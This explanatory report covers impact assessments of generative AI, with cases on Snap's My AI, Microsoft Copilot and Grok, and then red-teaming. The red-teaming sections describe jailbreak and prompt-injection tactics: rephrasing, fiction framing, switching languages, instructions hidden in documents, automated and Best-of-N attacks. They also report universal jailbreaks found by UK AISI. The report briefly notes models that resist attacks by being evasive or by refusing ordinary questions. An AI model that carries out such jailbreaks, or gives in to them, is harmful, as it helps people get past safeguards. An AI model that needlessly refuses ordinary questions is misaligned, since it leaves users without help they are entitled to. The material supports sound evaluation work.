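Some tests of generative models need no real person's data. For example, an auditor who varies the names on a job application can invent every applicant. Bias in the training data is harder to examine with invented data, and filters can cause such bias. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied a dataset whose makers had deleted every page containing a word from a list of banned terms. The filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English but only 6% of those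 in White American English. To find this, the researchers had to estimate the dialect of each document, which meant inferring something about the person who wrote it.

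## Can an impact assessment work for a model with no fixed purpose?

An impact assessment depends on knowing how people will use a system. EPIC recommended such assessments for generative AI too, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't choose whether it will draft an advertisement, summarise a patient's notes or keep a lonely teenager company.

### The steps of an assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR and ISO/IEC 42005 both set out the procedure in detail. Article 35 covers data protection impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data. ISO/IEC 42005, voluntary guidance that the two international standards bodies published in May 2025, covers assessments of any AI system, whether or not it uses personal data. It includes effects on groups and societies as well as on individuals, and benefits as well as harms.

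Suppose a hospital with 100,000 appointments a year wants software that predicts which patients will miss theirs, so that it can double-book slots that would probably go unused.

The hospital first describes which records the system reads, which company supplies it, who sees the predictions and how long the hospital keeps them. Under the GDPR, it must also consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. For example, the hospital may not need the software if text-message reminders would fill as many appointment slots.

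It then lists the people affected, including patients whose records the software reads, patients who are double-booked, and the receptionist who has to send one of them home. The GDPR tells organisations to seek the views of the people whose data they process, where appropriate.

For each harm, the hospital judges likelihood and severity. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends a grid that combines the two into an overall risk of low, medium or high. If the hospital double-books 5,000 slots a year and both patients turn up for 30% of them, 1,500 appointments will clash, so the harm is probable. A wait is a nuisance for most patients, but it could be severe for someone with a suspected tumour. People without a car or with unpredictable working hours miss more appointments, so they would face most of the clashes.

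The hospital next chooses measures to reduce the risk, such as never double-booking an urgent referral, and grades the remaining risk. Somebody with the authority to say no then decides whether to go ahead. If the remaining risk is still high, the GDPR requires the hospital to consult the regulator before it starts. The hospital must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for example because the supplier has added a new source of data.

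Other assessments follow a similar pattern. Irigoyen and colleagues explain that Canada publishes the results of its algorithmic assessment and that its Treasury Board can suspend federal projects that ignore the procedure. The EU AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment will apply to public bodies and some private deployers of high-risk systems, including lenders that score credit. They will have to identify the groups a system could harm before they first use it.

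### One model in two uses

Every step in the hospital's assessment drew on the purpose of the software. The developer of a language model could give the model's purpose as "responding to users' requests", which would be true but wouldn't help with the later steps. The GDPR allows one assessment to cover a set of similar operations with similar high risks. That helps a company with ten versions of one customer-service chatbot, but a general-purpose model's uses are not at all alike.

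Suppose an advertising agency and a hospital pay for the same language model. The agency uses it to draft advertisements, and the hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes for doctors before consultations.

| Question | What the developer can settle for the model | Advertisements | Patient notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model repeat its training text? | How often it does so under the attacks tested | A copied slogan could infringe a competitor's rights | A stranger's details could appear in a summary |
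| How often does it invent facts? | The rate on the developer's own test material | The copywriter can remove a false claim about the product | A summary could contain an allergy the patient has never had |
| What personal data do users give it? | Nothing beyond a guess | Usually very little | The health records of every patient |
| Who checks the output? | Nothing | A copywriter and the client | A doctor with a few minutes to spare |
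| Whom could an error harm? | Some broad groups | Consumers and competitors | Patients, especially those with long or unusual records |

If the developer reports invented statements in 1% of the model's summaries, the agency, which produces 200 drafts a week, should expect about two with an invention. A copywriter who knows the product will probably notice them. The hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day and should expect ten with an invention. Its doctors will miss some of these because they don't have time to read the original notes. If they catch 70%, they will miss three faulty summaries a day, or about 1,100 a year.

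The 1% figure may not apply to the hospital. The developer might have measured it on news articles, whereas medical notes are full of abbreviations such as "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. The hospital therefore needs its own test. If clinicians check 500 summaries of its own notes and find invented details in five, the true rate probably lies between 0.3% and 2.3%, a wide range that equates to between 3 and 23 faulty summaries a day.

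The hospital can't find out by testing whether the training data contained other people's medical records, which faults the developer found before release, or when the developer will next change the model. Its contract could require the developer to disclose some of this, but even the developer doesn't know everything the model has memorised.

Assessors can also lack ordinary facts about data handling. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a chatbot for office work that can search an organisation's emails and documents. The IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note from the security service for Dutch municipalities, told municipalities to limit unnecessary storage of prompts and replies because it was unclear how long Microsoft kept them. Without knowing the retention period, a municipality can't judge whether it is proportionate.

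### An assessment at each level

The usual proposal is for the developer to assess the model and pass on its findings, and for each deployer to assess its own use. Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) assigns each task to organisations with enough information or ability to act on the risk.

Under this profile, developers identify "reasonably foreseeable" uses, misuses and impacts instead of a single stated purpose. They also set limits on the risk they will tolerate, and consult the results before deciding whether to proceed with each major stage of development or deployment. The approach works well for popular uses, such as asking a chatbot about symptoms, because developers can easily foresee them. It works less well for a hospital that connects the model to its own prescribing software,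 and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their profile does not provide all the guidance that particular sectors and applications may need.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adopts a similar division from earlier research. Evaluators can often examine a model's energy use, leakage of personal data or hateful output without knowing how anyone will use it. Its effects on trust, inequality or people's jobs depend on deployment. Bias falls partly into both categories. A developer can find that a model tends to call nurses "she", but only a hospital using the model can find out whether its summaries describe women's pain in milder terms than men's, and whether doctors then take longer to treat women.

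Regulators have begun to ask about impact assessments of models themselves. In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Google's language model PaLM 2. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the inquiry concerns whether Google met any obligation it had to assess the impact on people before processing their data to develop the model.

Dividing the assessment between developer and deployer can leave a gap. The developer may assume that a clinician checks every summary, while the hospital assumes that the developer's accuracy figure covers clinical text. Both could complete an honest assessment without anyone examining how the model performs in the hospital. A developer can reduce this problem by stating the conditions under which its results hold, so that deployers know what they still need to test.

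### The EU's assessment of systemic risk

The EU has gone furthest in spelling out what the developer of a model should assess. In the AI Act, systemic risks are risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models that could spread widely and do serious damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance with the duty to assess and reduce them. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes risk assessment as a process of several steps, with evaluations throughout the model's life:

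1. The developer identifies systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model, evidence from elsewhere and scenarios of how the harm could come about, and estimates the probability and severity.
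3. It compares the results with levels of risk that it defined in advance, adds a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. It reduces unacceptable risks, or holds back or restricts the model. It reports its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office and keeps watching for problems after release.

Developers should complete the full assessment before they place a model on the market, according to *Transparency, copyright, security*, by the law firm Kennedys. Under the Code, they should also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. But developers decide what levels of risk are acceptable, and they have a commercial interest in that decision.

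This procedure doesn't need a fixed purpose because it starts from what the model can do. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack without knowing which customer might ask for it. But the procedure covers only a narrow set of harms. An invented allergy in a patient's summary could kill someone, but it is not one of the four risks, and a developer would probably not treat it as systemic. The chapter applies to models, not to the AI systems that other companies build with them. Developers should consider how their models might foreseeably be integrated into those systems, but the hospital still has to assess its own software, staff and patients.

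A separate chapter of the Code covers the information that deployers need for this. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers who sign it fill in a standard form with details such as the model's uses, datasets and energy consumption, keep it for at least ten years, and supply it on request to the AI Office and to those who build on the model. The detailed report on systemic risk goes to the AI Office, and the hospital may see only a published summary. The hospital would therefore learn what the model is for and roughly how the developer made it, but perhaps not how the model behaved in the most worrying tests.

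### What developers report

Reuel and colleagues measured how much developers disclose about social impacts that can be examined in the model itself. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources from after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a detailed account. They also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models.

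Developers' evaluations averaged 0.77 and those by third parties 2.64. Part of this difference comes from the study's design. The researchers searched for third-party work on each subject, so they mostly found evaluations that covered it, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it omitted. The trend in developers' reports is more informative. The table compares two periods, using averages calculated from the study's quarterly scores.

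| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.24 |

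Some of the decline may be due to new developers that never reported much, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early models and only vaguely for its latest. Environmental reporting fell most, although developers had already shown they could do it. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies did not want to look bad. Only 15 of the 186 release reports over the whole period, or 8%, mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Outsiders can't fill this gap by testing the model, because only the developer and its contractors know whom they employed and on what terms.

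The study covers what developers publish, which may be less than they assess. It leaves out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, on which some large developers report at length, and it doesn't cover the quality of the evaluations. Even so, a hospital wanting to build on a developer's findings about bias or privacy would often have found little to use. Another interviewee said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

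### Snap's five assessments

Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, is a well-documented case of a deployer assessing a chatbot built on another company's model. It began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI, which used OpenAI's technology, on 27 February. Its first assessment is dated three days before the launch. Snap revised the assessment on 13 April, six days before it opened My AI to all its British users, and twice more in May while the ICO was asking to see it.

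In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found these four versions inadequate, particularly on the risks to children (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) lists the faults. Snap had not properly explained how it used people's conversations for advertising. It had not considered whether people would tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box. It had graded risks in single words without giving reasons. It had written that the risks were "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, yet the versions it completed before the two launches contained no extra measures for them. This age group made up about 35% of My AI's daily users in the weeks when only paying subscribers had access.

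All four versions also recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers, which should have led Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap replied that its staff had agreed on "medium" and that nobody had noticed the wrong word through three revisions. The ICO contrasted this with Snap's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted a senior executive's signed statement.

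The ICO threatened to order Snap to stop processing British users' data for My AI until it had produced an adequate assessment. Snap sent a fifth version less than seven weeks later, on 22 November 2023. In it, Snap traced which data went to OpenAI and which to Microsoft, its advertising processor. Snap also assessed seven risks, including misleading answers and teenagers' reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and explained why it had rejected other safeguards. On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that this version complied with the law. It took no further action and made no final finding about the four earlier versions.

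Snap changed My AI as well as the impact assessment. In December 2023 it rewrote the notice that first-time users see, which had lost its warning against sharing sensitive information some months earlier. By February 2024 parents could switch the chatbot off on a teenager's account. It is unclear how many of the other safeguards in the assessment's fifth version, such as My AI's refusal to write school essays, came from the investigation.

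The ICO judged the quality of the assessment, not the safety of the chatbot. It made no finding on whether Snap was right that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with older online services. It relied partly on a High Court ruling about police facial recognition, which requires an organisation to exercise reasonable judgement after reasonable enquiry. That standard leaves a lot of room for opinion. In the fifth version, Snap rated the risk from users sharing sensitive data as probable and significant, and called the overall risk medium. It gave the risk of unsuitable content reaching teenagers the same two grades but called the overall risk high. A grid should give the same overall rating whenever the two grades are the same, so Snap must have used further judgement or made another mistake. The ICO reported both results without comment.

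### The Dutch assessments of Copilot

Two Dutch public buyers, SURF and SLM, had Microsoft 365 Copilot assessed on behalf of many organisations. SURF is the IT cooperative for education and research, and SLM is the central government team that deals with large software suppliers. Privacy Company, a consultancy, worked on SURF's assessment.

SURF published the result in December 2024. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that the 213-page document identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. SURF advised against using Copilot for the time being and promised to withdraw the advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the four high risks. For central government, SLM's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) left the decision on each use to the organisation concerned, which had to weigh, among other things, whether it had enough internal oversight and whether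 the use was aimed at processing personal data.

By September 2025 Microsoft had taken or announced enough measures for SURF to permit limited use. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists no high risks, two medium ones and nine low ones. The low ratings hold only if schools and universities take measures too, including blocking Copilot's access to Bing, writing clear rules for staff and students, and seriously monitoring the quality of the work. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), written by Microsoft's own public-sector lead, reports that a reassessment in May 2026 left the advice and the two medium risks unchanged.

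Microsoft could reduce one of those two risks by shortening the period for which it keeps certain diagnostic data, currently up to 18 months. Neither Microsoft nor a university can fully prevent the other, which is that Copilot produces inaccurate or incomplete statements about people. Kimmijser answers that Copilot supports users and does not decide for them, so they should review its output. This transfers much of the work to the deployer. Microsoft's filter to stop Copilot drawing conclusions about employees from workplace messages adds to the uncertainty. Privacy Company wanted more information about the filters and a way to adjust them. Without these, a user may not know that a reply leaves something out.

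The assessment appears to have had more effect here than in Snap's case. Microsoft altered a product that it sells far beyond the Netherlands, and Dutch institutions received a list of settings and duties. Microsoft might have made some of the changes anyway, and the 2025 ratings took account of measures that it had announced but not yet implemented. The buyers had an advantage because they could refuse the product together, before most of them depended on it.

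A shared assessment doesn't remove the need for local ones. According to Microsoft, the national assessment helps individual institutions carry out their own. Few could do all the work alone. Denmark's version, Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), has 245 pages, and a second version came out less than three months after the first. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) gives public bodies a template to adapt, which takes less work. The template broadly follows an Irish regulator's sample, but customers who use it are assessing Microsoft's product with a form Microsoft wrote.

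### The missing assessment of Grok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess systemic risks every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The social network X built the chatbot Grok into its service, and in late 2025 and early 2026 users used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images.

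On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), its questions include whether X carried out a special risk assessment of Grok's features and sent it to the Commission before deployment, and whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks. Opening the case does not prejudge its outcome, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

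*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), an opinion article based on a forthcoming study, reports that none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined how Grok and X fit together and concluded that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so the reports should have covered it.

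X's published reports can't have led to safeguards for a feature they didn't cover. In January 2026, after a public outcry, X restricted the editing of pictures of real people. The investigation was still open in early December.

The failure seems to lie more in what X chose to assess than in the method. People had used earlier software to make such images, so a list of an image editor's foreseeable misuses would probably have included this one. A model-level assessment would not have been enough. Grok's developer, xAI, signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, but the chapter's four compulsory risks do not include sexual images. Testing the model alone would also not have shown how quickly pictures could spread once X's users could request and share them in the same place.

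### Paperwork by the interested party

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that organisations construct impacts, rather than simply collecting them as facts, by choosing something measurable to stand for the harm people experience. If the company that wants to launch a system chooses alone, it may pick convenient measures that have little to do with the harm. The hospital, for instance, could count how often doctors correct the model's summaries. A low count might mean that the summaries are good or that the doctors are too tired to check them. Metcalf and colleagues wanted affected people to help decide what counts as an impact, and an outside body to hold the organisation to account.

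X's "low risk" rating and Snap's unexplained grades fit this criticism. Defenders of impact assessments can answer that both companies did their assessments badly and that better rules would help. They usually propose publication, outside review and the power to stop a launch.

Vergnolle could criticise X for leaving its chatbot out of its report only because the report was public, and the criticism came after the harm. Companies also resist publication. Snap at first declined to show its assessment even to the ICO, calling it a "live document". If publication is voluntary, developers can leave out whatever is embarrassing, as they appear to have done with energy use.

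Outside review can test an assessment's reasoning as well as its format. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and likelihood of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including those that use AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest the finding. A review after four reports can still correct the next one, but SURF's reviewers examined Copilot before SURF advised its members on whether to use it.

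A regulator's power to stop a system gives a company a reason to take the review seriously. After four thin assessments, Snap produced a far more detailed one within weeks of the ICO's threat. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but a fine comes later and leaves the launch decision with the company. When it closed the Snap case, the ICO urged developers in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market.

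With a general-purpose model, it also matters whether someone stops one use or withdraws the whole model. If the hospital's test goes badly, the hospital can stop using the model for summaries and keep using it to write letters. An order to withdraw the model would protect patients in every hospital, but would also take it away from the advertising agency. A regulator is therefore likely to reserve such an order for dangers that arise in almost any use. Deployers will make most decisions to stop, though they know the use better than they know the model.

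## What does red-teaming show about a generative model, and what does it leave unknown?

An impact assessment lists the ways a system could cause harm, and red-teaming checks some of them by attacking the system. EPIC recommended red-teaming for generative AI, as it had for older systems. A successful attack proves that a model can fail in a particular way, but even many unsuccessful attacks don't prove that it can't, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

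### Benchmarks, audits, penetration tests and red-teaming

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines and look up customers' prescriptions. The chain could test the chatbot in four ways.

| Test | What the testers do | What the pharmacy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Ask a fixed set of 1,000 questions about medicines and mark the answers | A score it can compare with other chatbots' scores |
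| Audit | Check the chatbot and the pharmacy's records against a set of rules, such as a discrimination law | Whether the pharmacy meets the rules |
| Penetration test | Try to break into the computers that store the prescriptions | Ways in that an intruder could use |
| Red-teaming | Try anything within agreed limits to make the chatbot cause harm, and change tactics when something fails | Examples of failures and the conversations that led to them |

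In practice the four overlap. Testers often collect their successful attacks into a benchmark so that they can repeat them on the next model. Such a benchmark measures progress against old attacks, and the developer may have trained the new model on the same prompts. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, argues that red-teaming is distinct from safety benchmarking, partly because a new ability can create a kind of harm that no benchmark yet measures.

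### The steps of an exercise

The pharmacy first chooses which harms to test for, such as unsafe doses for children, help with misusing painkillers, and disclosure of someone else's prescriptions. It should also identify who might cause each one. A tired parent could get a wrong dose without trying to misuse the model, while a stranger's prescriptions would probably interest a blackmailer. Testers mostly find what they look for, so they will probably miss any harm the pharmacy leaves off the list.

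Next, the pharmacy recruits testers. Pharmacists can recognise a dangerous dose, security specialists know how to attack software, and members of the public ask questions in ways neither group would think of. The pharmacy can also automate part of the work. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's free toolkit for this. One language model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a scoring program judges whether the attack worked. The attacking model then uses the conversation to write a better prompt. In a demonstration, the toolkit attacked a game chatbot that guards a password at each of ten levels of difficulty and obtained the first four passwords.

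Testers probe the chatbot by rephrasing a forbidden request, presenting it as fiction, switching languages, spreading the request over many innocent-looking messages, or hiding instructions in a document that the chatbot will read. They keep a full record because a failure is hard to fix if nobody can reproduce it.

Someone then has to judge the model's replies. Written criteria help, but many replies are borderline, and there may be too many replies for people to read. Suppose an automated judge checks 100,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. If it catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 95 harmful replies and 999 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the flagged replies will be harmful, and staff who read only those will never see the five harmful replies that the judge missed.

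To fix a failure, the pharmacy can add a filter, change the chatbot's instructions, remove its access to prescriptions or ask the model's developer to train the model further. It should then repeat the old attacks and try new ones, because a fix may stop only the exact wording that testers used. It should also check that the chatbot still answers ordinary questions, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss children's doses at all would withstand the attacks but be useless to parents.

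### What security and auditing contribute

Much of red-teaming comes directly from computer security, including written limits on what testers may do, the habit of thinking like an attacker, and privately reporting flaws to the people who can fix them. Ordinary software flaws still matter as much as before. In one of Microsoft's cases, the weakness in an AI video application was an outdated video-processing component, which a conventional security tester could have found.

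Red-teaming can borrow controlled comparisons from audits of predictive AI, such as changing the name on a job application to test a hiring model for bias. Microsoft's team did something similar to look for gender bias in an image generator. They wrote prompts about people such as a boss and a secretary without giving anyone's sex, generated many images for each prompt and labelled the results. Unlike the hiring test, the image test needs a person to decide what each picture shows.

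A generative model may answer the same prompt safely on one occasion and dangerously on the next, whereas many software exploits work every time on the same version of a program. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 20 attempts on average, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Lopez Munoz and colleagues give this randomness as one reason traditional red-teaming methods are insufficient for generative AI.

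Fixing a generative model is also less certain than patching software. A patch can close a particular security hole completely, while further training makes a type of reply less likely, and nobody can say exactly which other prompts will still produce it.

### What red teams have found

Anthropic ran one of the first large red-teaming exercises with language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks. In each attack, a worker talked to a model, tried to make it say something harmful and rated their own success. The models came in three sizes and four types. One type was a plain language model, and the others had different safety measures.

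Of the four types of model tested, those trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three showed no clear improvement with size. The hardest type to attack generated several replies and used the one that another model scored as least harmful, but it often resisted attacks by being evasive. Reviewers who read the conversations afterwards frequently disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the results partly reflect those workers' favourite tactics.

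A public exercise followed at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, reports in *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024) that 2,244 people attacked eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations. Each person had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to give a wrong answer to a sum or reveal a hidden credit card number. Judges accepted roughly 15% of the conversations as successful. That percentage is a poor measure of how safe the models were, since it depends on which challenges people chose and how skilled they were. A more useful finding was that successful attacks were often hard to distinguish from ordinary prompts, such as a request for a story, so a filter that looks for obviously hostile messages would miss them.

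Microsoft's lessons come from products rather than bare models, and they support some of EPIC's case. Its red team found that simple attacks often work at least as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that language models both amplify existing security risks and add new ones. But the paper describes the team's experience with selected cases and doesn't give failure rates for the 100 products, so readers can't tell how common any of the problems were.

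None of these exercises shows what happens when ordinary people use a system for ordinary purposes. NIST launched its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme in 2024 to fill this gap. It tests the same application at three levels. In model testing, evaluators check whether the application can do what its developer says. Red-teamers then try to make it break its rules, and in field testing people simply use it. One scenario in the pilot was a chatbot meant to discuss television series without giving away the plot. A red-teamer would try to trick it into revealing an ending, while a field tester might ask why a character seems nervous and learn too much from the reply. NIST used the pilot to try out its methods, not to certify products. The design is promising because it could show whether red teams find the same failures that users meet.

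The best evidence on change over time comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work on many such requests, for every system it had tested. The answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

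However, the attacks had become harder to carry out. The Institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the earlier system, but more than seven hours on the later one, where they had to invent a new attack. Developers had concentrated on preventing biological misuse, and the Institute often found it much easier to get systems to comply with other harmful requests. Some recent systems still failed against basic jailbreaks, and safeguards on open models were especially easy to remove.

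More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. Red-teaming is therefore useful because it shows a company where its defences are weak, and the company can usually strengthen them.

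Seven hours of expert time may not remain a good measure of security. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has automated an attack, later attackers no longer need as much expert time.

### Why the results are hard to compare

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed company exercises and academic research and found that the exercises differed in purpose, the version of the system tested, the testers' skills and resources, and what happened afterwards. Companies often stated the purpose vaguely and published only part of the results. A company's claim that it had red-teamed a model could mean anything from a weekend's work by its own engineers to three months of work by outside specialists. Feffer and colleagues warn that treating red-teaming as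 an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little to improve safety.

They don't recommend abandoning red-teaming. They propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including who the testers are and who will see the results. If companies published their answers, readers could at least tell why two exercises had reached different conclusions.

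Standards have developed slowly since then. The security nonprofit OWASP published a practical guide in January 2025, and NIST has issued several drafts. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NIST (2026) released a draft set of common terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a focus on agents, on 9 November. Shared terms would help two teams describe the same attack in the same way, but they don't settle how long to test, whom to recruit or what to publish.

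How to make red-teaming independent is also unresolved. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. A vendor that wants repeat work has some reason to be lenient. The problem is harder to solve than in financial auditing, because a useful test may require a version of the model with its filters switched off, which only the developer can supply.

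### No failures in 3,000 attempts

Even a perfect result has a limited meaning. Suppose the pharmacy's testers make 3,000 attempts and none of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

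(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a chatbot doesn't fail in 3,000 test attempts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or one in 1,000. This estimate uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n attempts without a failure. If the chatbot has ten million conversations a year, there could be up to about 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

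To bring the limit down to ten failures a year, the testers would need about three million attempts without a failure. At two minutes each, these attempts would take human testers 100,000 hours. Automation makes that many attempts practical, but the result then depends on the automated judge, whose error rate may be far higher than one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but red-team attempts are often variations on a few ideas. If the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 ideas with 100 versions each, and the chatbot responds the same way to every version of an idea, the pharmacy has effectively run 30 tests. The upper limit is then about 10% rather than 0.1%.

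Adversarial attempts also violate the assumption that the tests are a representative sample of real conversations, so the failure rate in testing can be higher or lower than the rate in use. If 60 of the 3,000 attempts had succeeded, the failure rate across the ten million conversations could be below 2%, because few customers try to trick a pharmacy's chatbot. It could also be higher, because someone who does can copy the best of the 60 attacks and repeat it. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), an automated attack tried up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each harmful request and eventually succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o.

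Small tests give more information when they measure how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply, rather than just recording a pass or fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured this likelihood even for prompts that had not yet produced a harmful reply. They used the most dangerous prompts in a small sample to predict the worst case in a larger one, and the method worked for samples up to 1,000 times as large. But the predictions hold only if the later prompts come from the same source as the earlier ones, so they can't anticipate a kind of attack nobody has tried.

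### From a harmful answer to actual harm

A red team usually stops when the model gives an answer it is supposed to refuse. UK AISI notes that the answer may be inaccurate, or a novice may be unable to use it. To find out whether someone could do more harm with the model than without it, researchers use an uplift study, which compares a group that has access to the model with a group that has only ordinary resources, such as the internet.

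*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) is the most demanding such study so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that modelled the steps for recovering a virus from genetic material. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

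The result makes a large uplift from those models unlikely for this kind of novice, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With groups this small, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the models raised the completion rate from about 7% to roughly 22%.

Many people attributed the failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by working in a laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by re-examining the participants' conversations and notebooks from one task, in which they had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them made the right product,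 which suggests that most failed in the laboratory step.

According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the practical step could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Those 29 may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case the rest would have done worse even with good advice. Still, poor advice from the models seems to have been part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial therefore provides little reassurance about current models.

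Results also depend on which part of the work researchers measure. UK AISI found that non-experts with access to advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus as people who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a success rate of about 54% for the group with models. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, so this result is compatible with the laboratory trial. An organisation would probably overestimate the danger if it measured only the plans, and could underestimate it if it relied on a small trial with last year's models.

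Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and their methods are not yet standard. In November, NIST asked for comments by 22 February on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Many harms don't need such a study. For example, a fake sexual image is harmful as soon as someone shares it, and making one takes no laboratory skills.

### Tests that the law forbids

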